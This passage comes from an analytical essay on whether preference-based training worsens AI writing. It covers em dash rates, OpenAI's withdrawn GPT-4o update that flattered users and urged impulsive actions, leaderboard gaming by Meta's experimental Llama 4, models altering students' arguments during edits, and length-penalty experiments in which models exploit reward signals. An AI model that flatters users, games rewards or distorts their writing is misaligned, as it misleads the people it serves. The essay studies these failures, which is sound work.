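| GPT-4.1 | 11.51 | 8.20 | 3.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.46 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.66 | 4.75 | 1.57 |

All four models stopped using Markdown when told to. GPT-4.1 kept most of its dashes, as the theory predicts, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost nearly all of them, which suggests that the instruction also covered dashes for that model. Freeburg attributes such differences to each company's post-training. Eight published human essays averaged 3.23 dashes per 1,000 words and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so even GPT-4.1's rate is within the human range.

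The only comparison of a model before and after post-training counts against the claim that raters make models use more dashes. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the Instruct version used none. Freeburg concludes that post-training can either amplify or suppress an existing tendency. That may be true, but it is hard to test because it allows for both results, as Freeburg acknowledges. Four dashes are also very little evidence of a tendency, and Freeburg didn't ask anyone whether they preferred text with more dashes.

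The dashes have other possible explanations. Sean Goedecke, whom Freeburg cites, points to digitised books from the nineteenth century, when writers used em dashes heavily. Raters might also associate the dash with educated writing. More than one of these explanations could be true, and existing measurements don't distinguish between them.

The drop in em dashes between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 shows how much a habit like this can change across one company's models. Freeburg cites a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had adjusted ChatGPT's use of em dashes in response to users' preferences. If companies adjust such habits deliberately, the rate in a released model reflects those decisions as well as its raters' tastes. A low rate like Llama's or a high one like GPT-4.1's therefore doesn't show whether the model's raters liked em dashes.

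## Evidence from products in use

Most complaints about AI prose concern commercial products, whose makers change many things in each update and disclose few of them. This makes it hard to separate the effect of training on approval from the effects of other changes. Released products can still show whether people approve of a model that serves them badly, and how much a company gains by tuning a model for approval.

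### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and partly blamed training on users' approval. The update began reaching users on 24 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and started restoring the previous version the next day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called the model overly flattering and said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

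According to the longer account, OpenAI trained these updates by fine-tuning the model on ideal answers, written by people or by existing models, and then running reinforcement learning with several weighted reward signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the votes probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

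A modest change in how reward signals are weighted can have a large effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than an equally good plain one on the primary signal, but 0.4 higher on users' votes. With the primary signal alone and β at 0.1, the optimal policy cuts the odds of the flattering answer to about a twentieth of their original value. If the reward is instead the average of the two signals, the flattering answer scores 0.05 higher than the plain one, and its odds rise by about 65%. These numbers are invented, but they fit OpenAI's account of changes that each looked beneficial but together made the model more flattering.

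The checks before launch didn't stop the update. Offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. These tests measure thumbs-up votes, choices between two answers and product use. They were unlikely to catch the problem, because the training had rewarded the model for those same votes. Ziegler and colleagues had warned in 2019 that it was perilous to evaluate a model with the people who had trained it.

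Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. Nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. The company weighed their unease against the good metrics and launched the model because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, let users opt in to an early trial and give hands-on testing more weight. In its first statement, the company also said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, though people may judge advice better once they know how it turned out. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people became much better at resisting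 an unreliable chatbot when they learned the correct answers.

The episode is good evidence that users can approve of a model that its maker considers worse, but weaker evidence about why the model got worse. OpenAI had changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment, and gave no results for the same update without the votes. It also didn't say what its primary signal was. If that signal came partly from preference judgements, then training on one kind of approval had been limiting the effect of training on another, and the problem was relying on quick votes by the person being flattered.

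In January 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly conceded that GPT-5.2 wrote worse than the older GPT-4.5, and attributed this to the company putting most of its effort into reasoning and coding. Both models had presumably been through approval-based training, so approval-based training alone can't explain the difference. Altman's explanation is plausible, but it is also convenient for OpenAI, since neglect is easier to fix than a flaw in the training method.

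### Votes and the attempt to correct for style

On Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site reveals the names afterwards, and votes cast when the names are known don't count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The site uses the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate each model's strength from the counted votes.

In August 2024, the site, then called Chatbot Arena, began offering a correction for style. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, the correction adds four features to the formula: the length of an answer, and its numbers of headers, lists and pieces of bold text. For each feature, the site takes the difference between the two answers and divides it by their total. An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 therefore counts as a large difference in length (0.33), while 520 against 500 counts as a tiny one (0.02).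 The formula then estimates how much each feature helps an answer win, whichever model wrote it:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

LMSYS rescaled the features to make these figures comparable. If one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, an increase of that size in length multiplies an answer's odds of winning by about 1.28, while the same increase in the number of lists multiplies them by only 1.03. When the formula leaves out length, the figure for lists more than triples, because longer answers tend to contain more lists. Voters' apparent preference for lists may therefore be largely a preference for longer answers.

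The correction changed the rankings considerably. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o at the time stayed first, so a model could rank first without help from its style. But like other adjustments for length, this one can penalise useful detail, such as step-by-step reasoning, as LMSYS acknowledges.

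Tone seems to matter too. In April 2025, Arena added emojis and tone to the correction, and used a Gemini model to classify each set of answers from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. They lost slightly even to very negative answers, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them.

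This doesn't necessarily contradict Cheng and colleagues' finding that warmth alone had no significant effect on ratings of advice, because the Arena figures don't hold anything else constant. For example, a model that refuses a request often sounds neutral or negative, but it loses the comparison because it didn't help.

### Llama 4 and the version nobody could download

That same month, Meta accidentally provided a test of tuning for votes. In its launch announcement for Llama 4 Maverick, which Willison reprinted, Meta advertised a leaderboard score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second, but Meta released a different model for public download.

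After users raised questions, the site published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder (2025) reported that its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. With style control, the experimental version dropped from second to fifth. The released version came 32nd when the site ranked it a few days later.

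Meta had not hidden the experiment completely. The entry's name included "Experimental", and the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. Meta said it was testing various versions of its models.

The Decoder cautions that the differences in score between models were often marginal, so the gap of 30 places may exaggerate the difference. Some older models also ranked above Claude models that many people used every day, so a low rank didn't necessarily mean a bad model. Still, the case suggests that a company can gain a great deal of approval by tuning a model for it.

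Length and formatting don't seem to explain most of the gain, since correcting for them lowered the experimental version by only three places. Its tone and emojis may explain more, because it also dropped when Arena corrected for those. Some of the gain may have come from better answers to people's questions. Meta didn't explain how it had customised the model, so the extra votes could have come from preference training, different example answers or just a change in the model's instructions.

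The site has since tightened its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, requires a company that enters a model before its release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released version differs, Arena removes the entry until it can test that version.

Companies can still test several unreleased model variants on Arena under anonymous labels and see the results privately. When critics complained that this favoured large companies, Arena replied that any company may submit as many variants as the site has capacity for. Picking the variant that voters like best is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models, and it pushes a product towards approval even if no training run uses the votes.

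### Checking the claims that voters can't

In May 2026, Arena added two corrections for votes collected when the site turned an ordinary chat into a contest, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. One corrects for voters favouring the answer on the left, and the other for their favouring models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. In August 2025, Arena had also stopped applying style control by default to its ranking of search assistants, after finding that style affected those votes differently.

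Arena took a more direct approach in July 2026, when it began checking facts. It samples contests at random, extracts the claims that someone could verify on the web, and has AI search agents estimate the chance that each is true. The answer whose claims have the higher average chance of being true wins the factual comparison. Arena doesn't penalize an answer for making no claims. Visitors can choose a ranking that gives 25% of the weight to these results and the rest to votes, though it isn't the default.

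Arena has checked more than two million claims this way. In ordinary chat, models made an average of five checkable claims per answer, and 87% of the claims were true. If errors were independent, about half of the answers with five claims would be entirely correct. Errors probably cluster in bad answers, so the actual share is likely higher, but a hurried voter would still have many errors to catch.

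Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as accuracy counted for more. This would happen even if voters had no preference for false claims, because a model at the top of one ranking will usually do less well on a second measure that has little to do with the first. Arena found a weak positive correlation between votes and accuracy, so voters don't seem to prefer errors, but their votes contain very little information about accuracy.

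The trend over time is more worrying. Models from nearly all companies have become more popular with voters, but when Arena compared flagship models by release date, only OpenAI's had also become steadily more accurate. The accuracy of Google's and Anthropic's models had stayed roughly the same for a year. OpenAI's progress suggests that this stagnation isn't inevitable. These comparisons don't show that approval-based training is the cause, because the models differ in almost everything. The fact-checkers are also AI systems, and Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* describes the checking as very pedantic.

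At the end of July 2026, Arena also introduced automatic rankings by reward models based on millions of its users' votes, according to its *Product Changelog*. If these reward models exaggerate people's preference for length, as the one that Singhal and colleagues trained on WebGPT did, the new rankings will favour long answers more than the voters do.

### What happens to other people's writing

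People also use these products to write and edit their own texts, so researchers can compare a model's changes with what the person wanted to say. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. 55 of them, chosen at random, could use GPT-4o mini however they liked, and the other 45 wrote without it.

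Among the people with access, 27 were heavy users, who generated roughly 40% or more of their text with the model. The share of neutral essays, which argued neither for nor against, was 68.9% higher in relative terms in this group than among people who wrote alone. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice. Yet they were about as satisfied with the result as the people who wrote alone, so OpenAI would not have learned about the lost voice from their thumbs-up ratings.

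The headline figure needs some caution because, although the researchers assigned access to the model at random, people decided how much to use it. Someone with no strong opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write, and would have produced a neutral essay anyway. People who used the model only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of the group without it. Even if the model did cause the neutrality, raters' preferences may not be the reason. As Lambert notes, companies train models to be neutral on sensitive topics, and that training could also affect answers to a harmless question about money.

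A second experiment avoids the problem of self-selection. Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model, and compared the models' revisions with the students'.

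The students made small changes that moved their essays in different directions, while the models made larger changes that, by an automatic measure of meaning, moved the essays in a shared direction. The models also replaced far more of the vocabulary. Even when asked for only minimal edits, they used 40 to 87% more adjectives and 31 to 56% fewer pronouns. The result is close to the dense, impersonal prose that Reinhart and colleagues found in post-trained models, but here it replaced a person's writing.

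Even a request to correct grammar could change an argument. One student concluded that the benefits of self-driving cars didn't outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America wasn't ready for them. The Claude model changed this to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, America is not ready". It reversed the comparison, so the conclusion no longer followed, and it dropped the "perhaps", which made the claim more confident.

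The researchers told the models to fix only the grammar but also gave them an expert's comments on how to improve the content. These conflicting instructions can't explain all the changes, because the models changed the essays' emotional language even more without the comments.

The same researchers looked at reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. The detector Pangram had classified 21% of about 75,000 reviews as AI-generated, although the conference forbids this. For roughly 9,000 papers, the researchers compared one AI-generated review with one written by a person. The AI-generated reviews gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13. (The abstract puts the difference at a full point, which doesn't match these averages.) The AI-generated reviews also commented less on whether a paper was clear or relevant, and more on whether others could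 reproduce the work or apply it on a larger scale.

Both reviews in each pair were about the same paper, so the paper's quality can't explain the difference. Differences between the reviewers might, because someone who breaks the rules to avoid writing a review may already be a more lenient or less interested judge. But the reviews show that the change in emphasis reaches professional work whose authors have a reputation to protect. The sevenfold rise of "rather than" in research papers suggests that the change in wording does too.

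Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that RLHF may be responsible. They argue that training a model to please people in general does not particularly reward preserving what one person meant, so the model may drift towards whatever most readers find convincing. They compare the result to clickbait. This would explain why the models added both emotional words and analytical language to the student essays. But they tested only finished products, so the idea remains a conjecture. A better test would give the same 86 drafts to an open model's checkpoints from before and after preference training, and check at which checkpoint the model starts removing the "perhaps".

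## How readers and professional writers judge the prose

An automatic measure of meaning showed that the models in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment moved students' essays in a shared direction, but it can't show that the essays got worse. Only readers can judge that, and they disagree. Professional writers who edited model prose made about eight corrections per 200-word paragraph. In several recent tests, however, ordinary readers preferred stories by ChatGPT to stories by people.

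### What editors mean by "slop"

People who dislike this prose often call it slop. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people with backgrounds in fields such as writing, journalism, linguistics and philosophy to define the word. The most common complaint was irrelevant content, which nine people mentioned. Factual errors and repetition came next, with seven mentions each.

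The researchers grouped the answers into seven faults and hired professional copy-editors to look for them. Three editors read news articles, some written by people, and models' answers to search queries. They said whether each text was slop, then highlighted the passages with faults. The table shows how common each fault was and how well the editors agreed on it, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

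| Fault | What it covers | Share of texts with it | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Repetition, formulaic sentence patterns | 74.5% | 0.15 |
| Tone | Unnatural, wordy or needlessly complex language | 70.9% | 0.24 |
| Relevance | Content that doesn't bear on the topic or task | 69.1% | 0.24 |
| Coherence | Poor organisation | 50.9% | 0.51 |
| Density | Too little content for the length | 49.1% | 0.55 |
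| Bias | Too much opinion, or too little where the text needs it | 32.7% | 0.73 |
| Factuality | False claims, misattributed quotations | 30.9% | 0.75 |

These figures overstate how much the editors agreed. Rare faults score high because editors mostly agree that they are absent. On Cohen's kappa, a stricter measure, no fault scored above 0.18.

The editors hardly agreed on whether a text was slop overall (their kappas ranged from −0.12 to 0.11). But they had similar views about where the news articles were weak, as 64 to 80% of the passages that one editor highlighted overlapped with another's.

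The editors were more likely to give that verdict to texts with any of the seven faults. Irrelevance had the strongest association, followed by low density and poor tone. The first two are failures of substance, so the editors generally seem to have minded empty writing at least as much as false claims. For the short answers to search queries, factual errors and poor structure mattered most. However, the editors gave their verdict before marking faults, and may have looked harder for faults in texts they had already judged unfavorably, which would exaggerate all these associations.

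GPT-5, working from the same guide, called 8% of the texts slop, compared with 34% for the editors. Its verdicts matched theirs no better than chance, but this is a weak criticism because the editors barely agreed with one another. Its leniency matters more, because GPT-5 could find faults in a text without judging the text bad. When Shaib and colleagues asked it about one fault at a time, it found something wrong in 80% of the news articles, almost the same share as the editors did, though seldom in the same passages.

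### Eight thousand corrections

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, had professionals fix AI-written prose as well as judge it. They took paragraphs from published fiction and non-fiction, mostly from *The New Yorker*, and used GPT-4o to turn each into a writing instruction. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B then wrote new paragraphs from the instructions. Their prompt included directions to be original and to avoid clichés and ornamental language.

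Eight writers with graduate training in creative writing edited 200 of the paragraphs and described each problem in their own words. The researchers merged the resulting 50 labels into seven classes of fault. Eighteen writers then made 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs:

| Fault | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | 28% |
| Poor sentence structure | 20% |
| Unnecessary or redundant exposition | 18% |
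| Cliché | 17% |
| Purple prose, lack of specific detail, and inconsistent tense, together | 17% |

One model described an expressway as "a concrete behemoth that cast long shadows over the desolate landscape", and the writer who edited the paragraph kept only the long shadow. Most edits replaced wording, while 18% mainly deleted text and 8% mainly added it. The three models had similar faults in similar proportions, and the scores the writers gave the paragraphs didn't differ significantly between models.

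People hired to edit a text will find something to change, and the collection contains no edits of human-written paragraphs for comparison. The first eight writers also knew they were editing a model's work, which could have lowered their opinion of it. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) reports that people who are confident in their own writing are more likely to rate a text lower when they learn that AI helped with it.

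The researchers' second experiment avoids most of these problems. Twelve of the writers ranked three unlabelled versions of a paragraph: the model's original, another writer's edit, and an edit the same model made by following examples of the writers' corrections. Across 600 rankings, the writer's edit came first 65% of the time and the model's original came last 60% of the time. The model's edit usually fell in between. Agreement among the writers was moderate, at 0.505 on a scale from 0 to 1, but much higher than the copy-editors' agreement about slop. Ranking versions of one paragraph is presumably easier than deciding whether a text is bad enough to be called slop.

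The models could improve their own paragraphs by following examples, so their default style isn't the best they can do. Chakrabarty and colleagues partly blame preference training for this style. They cite earlier work on raters' preference for verbose answers, and point out that a rater who dislikes both answers must still choose one. They didn't test either explanation. They also found the same odd phrases in all three companies' models. For example, the word "unspoken" appeared in about 15% of the models' paragraphs and was much rarer in the published ones. They suspect that the companies used overlapping training examples or trained on one another's output, which would make imitation part of the cause.

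AI judges are poor substitutes for these writers. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) assembled 4,729 judgements about which of two texts was better written, about 59% from experts and the rest from Arena's voters. GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 did little better than guessing, and some did worse. They did especially badly when one text was by a person and the other by a model. In one example, a model rated an AI-written passage above one by Annie Ernaux, the 2022 Nobel laureate in literature. Its explanation cited the AI version's emotional depth and described Ernaux's passage as too literal.

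Taste in writing varies, so some of these errors could be noise in the human judgements. But a reward model trained on the professionals' edits matched 74% of the judgements, so the judgements follow a pattern that a model can learn. A leading general-purpose reward model also did little better than chance. If a reward model can't predict which passage a professional would choose, raising its score won't reliably bring the prose closer to professional standards. The models tested as judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may well do better.

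### Readers who prefer the machine's stories

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University found in *Bot or not* (2026) that ordinary readers preferred ChatGPT's short stories to ones written by people. Each of 1,682 adults read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes, according to Infobae's *Textos de IA o escritos por humanos* (2026). Readers rated the ChatGPT stories 6% higher for quality and found them 8% more absorbing, Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports.

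The test wasn't blind, because the researchers labeled the stories for every reader as written by a person or by ChatGPT, often falsely. Both kinds of story got both labels, so the labels shouldn't explain why ChatGPT's stories did better.

Another 905 people read one story of each kind and guessed where each story came from. They were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other, and Sears and Weisberg conclude that the readers did no better than chance. Those who said they knew a lot about AI did better, but those who said they knew a lot about fiction did not.

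The fantasy author Mark Lawrence ran a blind test on his blog with eight fantasy stories of about 350 words, four by AI and four by established authors. The 964 voters couldn't reliably tell them apart and rated the AI stories higher on average, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026) describes a much smaller blind test, in which 20 people read two stories by GPT-4o and one by the famous Italian novelist Alberto Moravia. The AI stories did slightly better.

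These tests used very few stories. A sample of 1,682 readers gives a precise estimate of how people feel about six stories, but it is much weaker evidence about ChatGPT's fiction in general, because three different human stories might have won. Other tests have favoured human writers. *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024), from the University of Florida, reports that researchers there found ChatGPT's stories nearly as good as people's but less engaging. Results for poems are also mixed, and they depend partly on whether a person first picked out the model's best attempts.

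Still, three tests with different readers and different stories all favoured the AI, though one did so only slightly. It is therefore hard to argue that people generally enjoy AI prose less than human prose in very short fiction. The human writers were not always weak, since Lawrence's included prize-winners.

Weisberg's explanation is that people found the AI stories easier to read and understand. That fits typicality bias, the preference for familiar wording. Clichés that a professional would cut may help make a story easy to follow. If raters respond to stories as these readers did, training on their choices would make a model's stories smoother and more predictable, even though each rater would be reporting a real preference.

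### The name on the story

Believing that AI wrote a text usually lowers people's opinion of it. In the Villanova experiment, stories did about 3% better when readers thought a person had written them, according to Il Foglio. That is smaller than the advantage the ChatGPT stories had on either measure. The Florida researchers likewise found that an AI label lowered ratings even when a person had written the story. The University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing* (2026) describes research there in which people judged identical writing less authentic and less enjoyable if they thought AI had assisted with it.

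Readers may mark down writing they know is by AI more when they can compare it with a human author's. In an experiment in *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing* (2024), revealing whether a human or an AI wrote each synopsis lowered the AI synopses' scores and left the human scores about the same. Readers who wrongly believed that AI had written every synopsis also gave the human ones lower scores for readability.

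*Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect of labels on ratings of short fiction. Stories labelled as human averaged 4.72, those labelled as AI averaged 4.52 and those with no label averaged 4.37. But the study had only about 250 readers in three groups, and ratings varied so much that two groups would need to differ by about 0.4 to stand out from chance. The gap between the human and AI labels was 0.2, or about 4%, which is close to the Villanova figure. The result is therefore consistent with either a small penalty for the AI label or none.

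The penalty makes complaints about AI prose harder to interpret. A reader may dislike an email partly because they know a chatbot wrote it, and would have found the same email acceptable from a colleague. People can also admire a text before they suspect that a model wrote it.

Experienced judges may have rewarded AI prose at the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize when they took it for human work. Readers online accused three of the five winning stories of being AI-generated, and a detection tool also flagged them, according to Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*. A separate check by the prize's publisher was inconclusive. A claim of AI authorship at the 2026 Caine Prize also rests on detectors, and the author's agency disputes it. People can also write in the style that detectors flag, so a detector's result doesn't prove who wrote a particular story. If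 the suspicions are wrong, readers have begun to mistake human prose for AI prose.

### One story or a hundred

The professionals and the ordinary readers differed in how much they read as well as in training. Each Villanova participant rated a single story, while the writers who edited paragraphs for Chakrabarty and colleagues worked in batches of 25, and some edited more than 100 paragraphs. A person who reads one paragraph will probably not notice the word "unspoken", but it appeared in 15% of the paragraphs, or about four in a batch of 25. If the uses were spread at random, fewer than one batch in fifty would be free of it.

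One of the writers emailed the researchers about another such habit. The models kept writing that something "seemed to" happen when it did happen. The writer called this "not technically wrong it's just inelegant", but mentioned it because it was so common in the excerpts. A rater comparing two answers would have little reason to object to it, just as Zamaraeva and colleagues' annotators found most single uses of "rather than" inoffensive.

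The effect could grow as readers get better at recognising AI's style. Weisberg thinks that people can learn to do this with practice, as they learn to recognise an author's voice. Readers who have learned it may know or suspect that a model wrote a text even without a label, and may then judge it as harshly as if it were labelled. If so, a stylistic habit that readers liked at first could later make them rate the same story lower. None of these experiments followed the same readers long enough to test this.

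Sales figures are slightly better evidence of what people choose over time. A study by Tuhin Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published titles found that books with signs of AI generation sold less than those written by people, according to Dan Holloway, news editor of the Alliance of Independent Authors. Readers may have tired of the prose or avoided books that looked machine-made. But people who produce books quickly with AI may also spend less on covers and marketing. A book also has to hold a reader's attention for far longer than 350 words.

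Exposure is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Writers learn to cut exposition that a reader can infer, and they value surprising details that a casual reader might find distracting. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' ranking experiment, writers preferred the edited paragraphs even though they hadn't seen them before. Their standard doesn't necessarily suit every purpose, since someone who wants directions to a clinic or a bedtime story for a child may be better served by a plainer or more familiar version. Models also seem able to meet the professionals' standard, judging by the result stated in the title of *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025).

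"Degraded" can mean at least three things, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. If it means less enjoyable for someone reading one short story, most of these tests suggest the opposite. Enjoyment is a poor guide to the quality of advice and factual answers, because people in the earlier experiments gave high ratings to flattery and to mistakes they hadn't noticed. If it means worse than what a professional would write, the blind rankings support it well for the models of 2024. The third meaning, that the prose becomes tiresome when people read a lot of it, fits the complaints best but has been tested directly the least, and preference judgements barely measure it.

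Under any of these meanings, showing that approval-based training made a model's prose worse requires comparing its prose from before and after that training. The studies above compared finished models' prose with human writing or with edited versions of itself. A model's prose could fall short of a professional's and still be much better than it was before preference training. Anand and colleagues' human evaluators favoured post-trained text over base models' text, but that comparison covered all of post-training, not just the preference stage. Professional writers would need to read dozens of unlabelled texts from checkpoints just before and just after the preference stage to say whether it made the writing worse by their standards.

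## Experiments that change the training signal

If approval-based training causes a fault in a model's prose, changing what the training rewards should reduce that fault. A clean test would change only the reward and keep the model, prompts and algorithm the same. Bharadwaj and colleagues' corrective data changed what reward models favoured, but testing the effect on prose requires training a language model on a changed signal. Several teams have done this for length and accuracy. Few of them asked people to read the results, so there is much less evidence on style.

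### Charging for length

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on two sets of human preferences, one for conversations with an assistant and one for summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred answers were about 5% longer than the rejected ones in the conversations and about 8% longer in the summaries. After training, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data.

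To correct this, they subtracted a small charge, α, for every token. The formula for the optimum then becomes:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp((r(y) − α·|y|)/β)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. If α is 0.01, an extra 100 tokens lower the reward by one point. On the Bradley-Terry scale, raters would have to prefer the longer answer by about 2.7 to 1 before it received the higher reward after the penalty.

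DPO has no separate reward to subtract from, so the charge has to go into the way the model learns from each pair. Ordinary DPO tries to widen this gap between the chosen answer, y_w, and the rejected one, y_l:

β · log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β · log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))

Park and colleagues add α(|y_w| − |y_l|) to the gap, where |y_w| and |y_l| are the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. When the chosen answer is longer, the gap starts out wider, so the model learns less from that pair than it would if the chosen answer were shorter.

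With the length penalty, answers stayed much closer to their original length than with ordinary DPO at the same β, and GPT-4, acting as judge, rated them about as highly. Among models that wrote at the same length, those trained with the penalty had win rates higher by close to 20% on conversations and 15% on summaries. Ordinary DPO kept answers short only when a large β held the model close to its starting point, while the penalty let the model move further from it. Much of the improvement from preference training therefore didn't depend on longer answers.

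The two methods also learned at different speeds. On the conversation data, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the data, when its answers were already almost twice as long as before training. Its answers then kept getting longer, but its win rate didn't improve. The model trained with the length penalty improved steadily and finished with a higher win rate and answers about half as long.

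Park and colleagues also found where the extra length came from. They calculated DPO's implicit reward from how much training had changed an answer's probability. This reward had little or no relation to length on the original data, but length accounted for 30 to 46% of its variation on new answers that the models wrote. An audit of the original data would therefore have missed the problem. They tested only one small model size, and no human judged the results.

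### The same reward with gentler training

*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) kept the reward model fixed and changed how the language model learned from it. Many reinforcement learning algorithms limit each update by clipping. They compare a token's probability before and after the update and stop rewarding the change once the ratio leaves a narrow range, but they don't pull the probability back. The new method, CFPO, pulls it back with a penalty that grows with the square of the change.

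Researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with CFPO and with RLOO, a standard method that uses clipping. AlpacaEval uses an AI judge, while IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions exactly.

| Model | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 3.5 | 5.2 | 59.6 |
| After RLOO | 18.2 | 7.3 | 47.0 |
| After CFPO | 17.1 | 11.3 | 55.6 |

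RLOO has the highest raw win rate, but its answers grew longer during training, and correcting for length removes most of its lead over the starting model. It also became much worse at following exact instructions. The corrected score is probably the better guide to what people like, since *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that correcting AlpacaEval for length raised its agreement with Arena's rankings from 0.94 to 0.98.

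Both models learned from the same reward model, so what it rewards can't explain the difference between them; RLOO exploited it more heavily. It is therefore difficult to blame raters for a model's long-windedness without knowing how its developers trained it. CFPO still lowered the model's IFEval score by four points, so gentler training reduced the damage but didn't remove it.

### When the charge causes a new fault

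A length penalty can also make answers worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports an experiment on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with three sizes of penalty and four training runs for each. The average answer shrank from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the largest one, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy fell from 56% to 41% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that it answered in its own words. Its confidence also became a less reliable guide to which answers were right. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change.

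The paper attributes this to optimisation moving from one feature that the reward model scored highly to another. When a model has to be brief, dropping a hedge both saves words and tends to raise the score. The experiment doesn't rule out that the shorter answers also left out reasoning that had helped the model get the answer right.

Without the length penalty, the same RLHF changed neither confidence nor accuracy, which is evidence that training on a reward model doesn't always make a model overconfident. A developer who added the penalty to fix long-windedness, the most obvious complaint, would have made the model overconfident, which is harder to notice.

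A penalty on length might also increase sycophancy, by favouring replies that agree with the user. In 14,375 replies by eight models to people who had described a personal conflict, replies that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. In the training experiment, however, sycophancy didn't change significantly.

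A fixed penalty per token also discourages useful detail, so newer methods penalise length more selectively. According to *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Nano by comparing the lengths of several answers to the same prompt and giving a brevity bonus only to answers of sufficient quality. The paper's own method gives brevity more weight when the better answers are close in quality, and less when one is clearly best.

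### Rewarding true claims

Accuracy is harder to reward than brevity because someone has to check the facts. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) report in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* that professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes to check one short biography written by a model. That is three times as long as Wen and colleagues' evaluators had for each answer about a story.

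Tian and colleagues therefore automated the check. They had a 7-billion-parameter Llama model write several answers to each prompt, and GPT-3.5 split each answer into individual claims. A smaller model then checked the claims against Wikipedia. In each pair of answers, they labeled the one with the larger share of supported claims as preferred. They trained the Llama model on these pairs with DPO, a standard method, but the preferences were based on accuracy instead of human approval.

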